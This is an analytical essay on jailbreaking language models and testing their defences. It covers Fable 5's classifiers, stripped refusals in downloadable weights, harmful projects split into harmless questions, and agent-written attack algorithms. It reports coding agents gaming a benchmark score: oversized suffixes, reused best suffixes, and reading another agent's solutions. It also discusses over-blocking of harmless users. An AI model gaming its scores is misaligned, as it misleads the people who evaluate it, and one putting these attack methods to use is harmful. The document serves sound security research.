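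Fable 5 shows how hard it is to interpret a test that finds no universal jailbreak. According to SC Media's summary of the model's system card, a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work found no universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards and two that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Access returned on 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations of the technique.

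People also disagree about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported on a researcher's jailbreak claim that Anthropic disputed. The company said that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only publicly available information. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools gets the lowest rating, even if it works on every task.

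### The cost to harmless users

Fable 5's classifiers block requests for help breaking into computer systems, even from security professionals testing their clients' systems, because these requests can look just like a criminal's. The classifiers also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

When a classifier is triggered, the system usually sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user gets a worse answer instead of none. Many of these switches were avoidable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent, which mostly helped people with everyday questions about health and education.

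Developers can also reduce refusals of legitimate requests by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Vetting a customer is a more ordinary task than judging a request from its text, which is hard, though someone could still steal or misuse an approved account.

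### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and downloadable weights

A filter protects a model only when the person running the model also runs the filter. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the filter, leaving only refusal training. That training was very weak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested for FAR.AI in May and reported on in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every dangerous request they made in plain words, but three simple attacks succeeded between 98 and 100 percent of the time in every field tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

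The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes and required no expertise in machine learning. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy to write many of the test questions for their comparison of closed models.

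Struppek and colleagues attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could add filters and block the published jailbreak. It can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is one of the few safeguards that remain when someone downloads the weights.

How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models. If the same gap applies to dangerous abilities, filters on a leading closed model keep a new ability away from most attackers for less than a year. Other developers can use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the next downloadable model might help attack.

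### Harmful projects made of harmless questions

Someone can also get around filters by splitting a harmful project into questions that a student or an engineer might ask, and better classifiers may not close this gap. Similarly, a customer who wants the ending of a novel could avoid asking who did it and instead ask who inherits the house, who had a key to the greenhouse and who was away on Tuesday. Any of these answers might appear in a review, but together they point to the culprit.

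Some participants in Anthropic's first programme tried splitting requests, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype they attacked refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so it would have blocked many innocent questions too. FAR.AI's comparison doesn't measure the problem, because Timm and colleagues deliberately avoided requests whose harm depends on a stated purpose. Their example is someone asking how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd, which is an ordinary question about getting a gun if the purpose is removed. Leaving such requests out makes it easier to decide whether a reply is harmful, but split requests are made of questions that seem ordinary when the purpose isn't stated.

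A larger safety margin would catch more of the pieces, but it would also block people who ask the same questions for good reasons. Anthropic also monitors usage after the fact, which could reveal a pattern across several conversations. The pattern is harder to detect if the questions never set off a classifier, or if the person spreads them over several accounts.

The attacker also needs to know which questions to ask, recognise wrong answers and fit the pieces together. The novices Sharma and colleagues had in mind mostly can't do this, so split requests are a greater concern with people who already have some training. But a less guarded model could supply part of the missing knowledge, and no company can see what its users ask a competitor's chatbot or a model on their own computers.

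## Claudini: attack algorithms written by AI agents

Testing a defence properly takes expertise, because someone has to work out why the usual attacks fail and then write a better one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this for image classifiers. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave part of this job to AI coding agents. The agents received code for more than 30 published attacks, mostly GCG and its relatives, and had to write better ones. The researchers released their first results in March 2026 and have since added more agents and controls to the paper.

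### Writing prompts and writing algorithms

Claudini's agents wrote search programs, and those programs found the suffixes. The agents did not write any jailbreak prompts themselves, whereas in PAIR and TAP a language model writes the prompts directly.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) took that second approach in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They told four reasoning models, which plan at length before they answer, to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests. Each conversation ran for ten turns without human help. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

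The headline success rate was 97.14 percent, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any attacker got a reply with the top score of 5 from any target at any turn, so each request had 360 chances. If every reply had an independent 1 percent chance of scoring 5, the success rate would be about 97 percent. The results for single targets are more useful. At least one of the four attackers succeeded on 90 percent of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 61 percent to GPT-4o and 3 percent to Claude 4 Sonnet.

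The conversations clearly mattered, since no target gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4 percent of the requests when asked directly. Hagendorff and colleagues also tried a non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, as the attacker, and only 4 of 900 replies scored 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. One model is weak evidence for that, especially as one of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, also did badly. It often revealed its strategy to the target or mixed up its role with the target's.

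The attacking models also had more help than the word "autonomous" suggests. Their instructions included persuasive strategies and advice on handling refusals, and the models mostly used these strategies. A brief instruction to jailbreak the target didn't seem to work.

### The research loop

The first agent in the Claudini experiment was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code program on a computing cluster. It read the existing attacks and their scores, proposed a new attack, wrote the code, ran it, looked at the result and started again. The idea came from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which an agent tries to improve a small language model by repeatedly editing its training code. People could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

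Panfilov and colleagues scored each attack by its token-forcing loss, averaged over a few training targets. To make the comparison fair, they gave every attack the same compute budget, usually $10^{17}$ operations. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations, and computing a gradient takes another $4NT$. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of text, the usual budget allows about 290,000 checks of a candidate suffix, slightly more than in a standard GCG run.

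In one series of experiments, each target phrase was ten tokens picked at random. A random phrase has no meaning for an attack to exploit, so a low loss has to come from a better search. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B until it stopped making progress, then on Llama-2-7B, and finally on Gemma-7B.

### The two tests

The first test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a written safety policy. A company might use it as a filter in front of a chatbot. The attack succeeds if the model classifies a harmful request as safe, so an attacker would still have to get past the chatbot's own refusals.

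The agent developed its methods against this model, and the researchers then tried them on 40 new requests from ClearHarm about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 48 percent and the best agent-written one on 80 percent. The difference of about 13 requests is unlikely to be due to chance.

The second test was a prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The attacker had to make the model print one particular word instead of following any of 50 harmless instructions. The researchers used methods that the agents had developed on random targets and unrelated models. The success rate rose from 82 percent with the best earlier method to 100 percent.

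The second test reused the algorithm to find new suffixes, which required full access to Meta-SecAlign's weights. The result therefore shows that the agents had found a generally better way to search, but not that suffixes transfer between models.

Both tests also suit the token-forcing loss unusually well, because the attacker only needs the model to produce a target phrase, either a verdict of "safe" or a single word. In an ordinary jailbreak, the model must go on to give a harmful answer after the target phrase. Neither test shows whether the agents' methods would get more harmful answers out of a chatbot.

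Panfilov and colleagues first reported 40 percent on the safeguard model, compared with at most 10 percent for earlier methods, and 100 percent on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 56 percent. In the revised paper, the earlier methods look much stronger, and the lead on Meta-SecAlign has shrunk from 44 points to 18.

### How much came from the agents

One possible explanation for the agents' success is that nobody had ever tuned the old attacks properly. To check, the researchers used Optuna, a standard program for choosing an algorithm's numerical settings. It made 100 trials for each of the 25 best earlier methods. They also ran the safeguard search a second time from the start, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single run, and repeated the random-target experiment with three other agents. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better:

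| Source of the method | Training targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Tuning alone more than halved the training loss, so part of the gap between old and new attacks came from poor tuning of the old ones. The improvement was smaller on new targets, which suggests that some of the settings suited only the targets used to choose them. Two of the agents then did far better than tuning alone could. Opus had overtaken the best tuned method by its sixth experiment. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, the methods from Opus and Kimi both reached a 100 percent success rate, and the one from GPT-5.5 reached 92 percent.

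The advantage varies a lot between models, however. Averaged over five models, the best method from Opus had a loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier method. Most of that lead came from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, one of the models used to develop it, the Opus method did worse than plain GCG, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15. It also did worse than an untuned older method on Gemma-2-2B, with a loss of 1.41 compared with 0.27.

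Some earlier attacks were also tested without their best parts, because Panfilov and colleagues removed anything specific to jailbreaking in order to compare only the searches. For example, they ran Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search without its handwritten template and starting suffixes. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a method can rank low in this comparison and still be a strong jailbreak.

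In the most revealing control, Opus worked without the library of earlier attacks, and its best training loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. If these losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, a loss of 0.12 means that the model gives each token of the target phrase a probability of roughly 89 percent and produces all ten tokens about 30 percent of the time. At 2.12, each token has a probability of about 12 percent, and the whole phrase has less than one chance in a billion. Without the library, Opus also did worse than the best earlier method did after tuning.

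This fits the account of Panfilov and colleagues, who saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents recombined published components, adjusted the settings, and added a few ways for the search to escape when it got stuck. The researchers call the result a lower bound on what research agents can do, since the agents could only test complete attacks and had little chance to investigate half-formed ideas as a person would. That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it. It does show that a much better attack could be built from three years of published ones, which nobody had done.

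### Gaming the score

After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Opus stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It tried random starting points until one happened to score well, used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, and started each run from the previous run's best suffix. The reported loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.03.

A saved suffix or a lucky starting point helps with the request that produced it and with few others. Suppose a customer of the bookshop hires an assistant to invent better ways of getting endings out of its chatbot, and tests every idea on the same novel. The assistant can get a perfect score by reusing the sentence that worked last time, and the customer won't find out until they try a second novel. Similarly, the agent's late versions did poorly in the final evaluation, which used requests the agent had never seen.

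Testing on new targets doesn't expose every shortcut. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, found within eight attempts that the suffix was longer than the random phrase it had to make the model produce. The agent could therefore put the phrase itself into the starting suffix. This works for any random phrase, and the loss on new targets was only 0.04, the lowest of all. But on Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned older method. The researchers told the agent to stop using it and left that version out of the main comparison.

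In another run, the Codex agent found that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read the Claude agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from before that point. Anyone who relies on such agents to test a defence will need new targets, a second kind of task and someone to read the code.

### Without gradients, and with unfamiliar code

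All of Claudini's attacks need the target model's weights, so they can't be run directly on GPT or Claude models. The research loop doesn't need them. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite a program that generates jailbreak prompts, using only the text of the targets' replies. On models the agent hadn't practised on, the prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the strongest existing collection. The whole project cost \$116 and took about 15 hours.

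Gautam and colleagues also limited what the agent could change. Late in each run, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 46 percent of the time when the agent could only adjust numbers, 64 percent when it could also add new templates, and 79 percent when it could rewrite the whole program. As with Claudini, tuning the numbers accounted for only part of the gain. But the same three judge models guided the search and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from prompts that suited those judges.

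Both experiments gave the agent working code and a clear score after every attempt. An attacker trying to break somebody else's defence usually has to get it running first. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on this less convenient task. It contains 51 implementations of defences for image classifiers, taken from public research code, and 24 more that were rewritten for a teaching course to be easy to read. An agent had to write an attack that cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

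Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching examples (75 percent) but far fewer of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real code, breaking 11 of 51 defences (21 percent). It got 31 of the 51 to run in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. The agent never found a way round misleading gradients, the trick that Athalye and colleagues had exposed in 2018. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a programming library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

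These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 21 percent figure is weak evidence of what a current agent could do. The kinds of failure are still a useful warning, since an agent may fail to break a defence because of an outdated library rather than the strength of the defence.

### A minimum test for new defences

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to survive attacks by such agents, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. Using agents would make adaptive tests much easier to run, because an agent can fit an attack to a defence without taking up an expert's time.

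*Heads of Security* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection that adds learned gates to a model's attention. It also used an agent to adapt one of Claudini's published attacks to this defence. The adapted attack was stronger than the original in every comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, including those with other defences.

Adapting the attack also changed the ranking. In 100 AgentDojo scenarios, the original attack succeeded 55 percent of the time on the undefended model and 71 percent on one with SecAlign training, as if the training had made the model more vulnerable. With the adapted attack, the rates were 82 and 83 percent, which is no real difference. So running Claudini's published attacks unchanged isn't enough. As a fixed set, they have the same weakness as any other stock attack, and the proposal only makes sense if the agent works on the defence being tested.

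Large models are difficult to test because they need so much compute. A model with 70 billion parameters takes over twenty times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-OSS-20B, which uses only about 3 billion at a time. *Heads of Security* tested the larger Llama model on just 20 scenarios. The adapted attack succeeded in 12 without a defence, 6 with Meta-SecAlign and 7 with the new defence. Both defences seem to help, but a difference of one scenario is too small to show which is better.

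Meta-SecAlign also shows that a single attack success rate is not enough to judge a defence. Claudini's methods succeeded against it every time when they had to make it print a word, and the adapted attack succeeded 30 percent of the time when it had to make an agent act. *CoDeL* (2026) reports 18.9 percent on *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that writes injections for the particular agent and defence under test. The earlier adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent. Whether a defence "survives" depends on the task, the attacker's access and the budget, so a rule that requires survival has to specify all three.

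It would have to specify the agent as well, because the developer still has an interest in seeing the attack fail, even when an agent writes it. A defender who used GLM-5.1 would face a much weaker attacker than one who used Opus or Kimi, and could honestly report that the defence had held. The same is true of a defender who gave the agent few earlier attacks to build on.

The test is hard but not impossible for defences to pass, at least when attackers have no gradients. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences against prompt injection. The filter PIGuard blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28 percent of *AutoDojo*'s attacks through. Some defences that restrict how the whole system operates still gave protection.

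The proposal seems right as a necessary condition for any defence that claims to withstand a determined attacker, but passing wouldn't prove that claim. Claudini-style agents search for suffixes, so a developer who used only them would miss attacks in which a person builds up to a request over several turns, the kind that worked best in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Whether to publish the attacks

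Panfilov and colleagues released all the attacks their agents discovered, along with the code for testing them. They argue that the attacks have little potential for serious misuse because they need the model's weights and aren't a dramatic advance. They also argue that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find them anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case, pointing out that the code for most jailbreaks is already public and that well-understood threats are easier to defend against.

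Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue more generally, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends, among other things, on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the same thing independently.

Repeating the experiment looks easy for anyone with a coding agent, some processors and the published literature, so withholding these particular attacks would gain little time. But the control without the library weakens the broader claim that publication makes no difference to attackers. The weaknesses would exist anyway, but earlier published attacks helped the agents find much better ways to exploit them, and each new release gives later agents more to work with.

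Whether defence is possible depends on who runs the model. Someone who wants harmful answers from a downloaded model hardly needs a better suffix, since a few training updates can remove its refusals. The attacks are more useful against a company that runs an open model as its filter or email assistant. An attacker can't retrain the company's copy, but can search for a suffix on their own identical copy. The company can add other layers of protection, though it may not know that it needs them. This is the main risk that remains despite the white-box requirement, and the researchers don't address it in their case for publishing.

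Other researchers have made different choices about what to release. Hagendorff and colleagues withheld their attackers' instructions, the 70 requests and the conversations, and share them only with researchers who ask. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), the researchers say they will release their code and trained attack models but not the finished prompts, because using a prompt takes no skill or computing power. That reasoning supports releasing Claudini's programs, which do nothing until someone runs them on a suitable model, and counts against Gautam and colleagues' plan to release 400 prompts, half of them developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

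Reporting an attack to developers before publishing it doesn't always achieve much. According to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers reported their jailbreak to Anthropic in April and again in May 2026 but got no meaningful feedback. OpenAI thanked them and passed the report on. The researchers decided to withhold their findings for now to give both companies time to respond. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attack research, found that some papers release their code, some delay it and some describe how they warned the developers. The survey takes no position on which is right, but it calls for a more uniform practice and recommends contacting companies before publishing any attack that transfers to their models.
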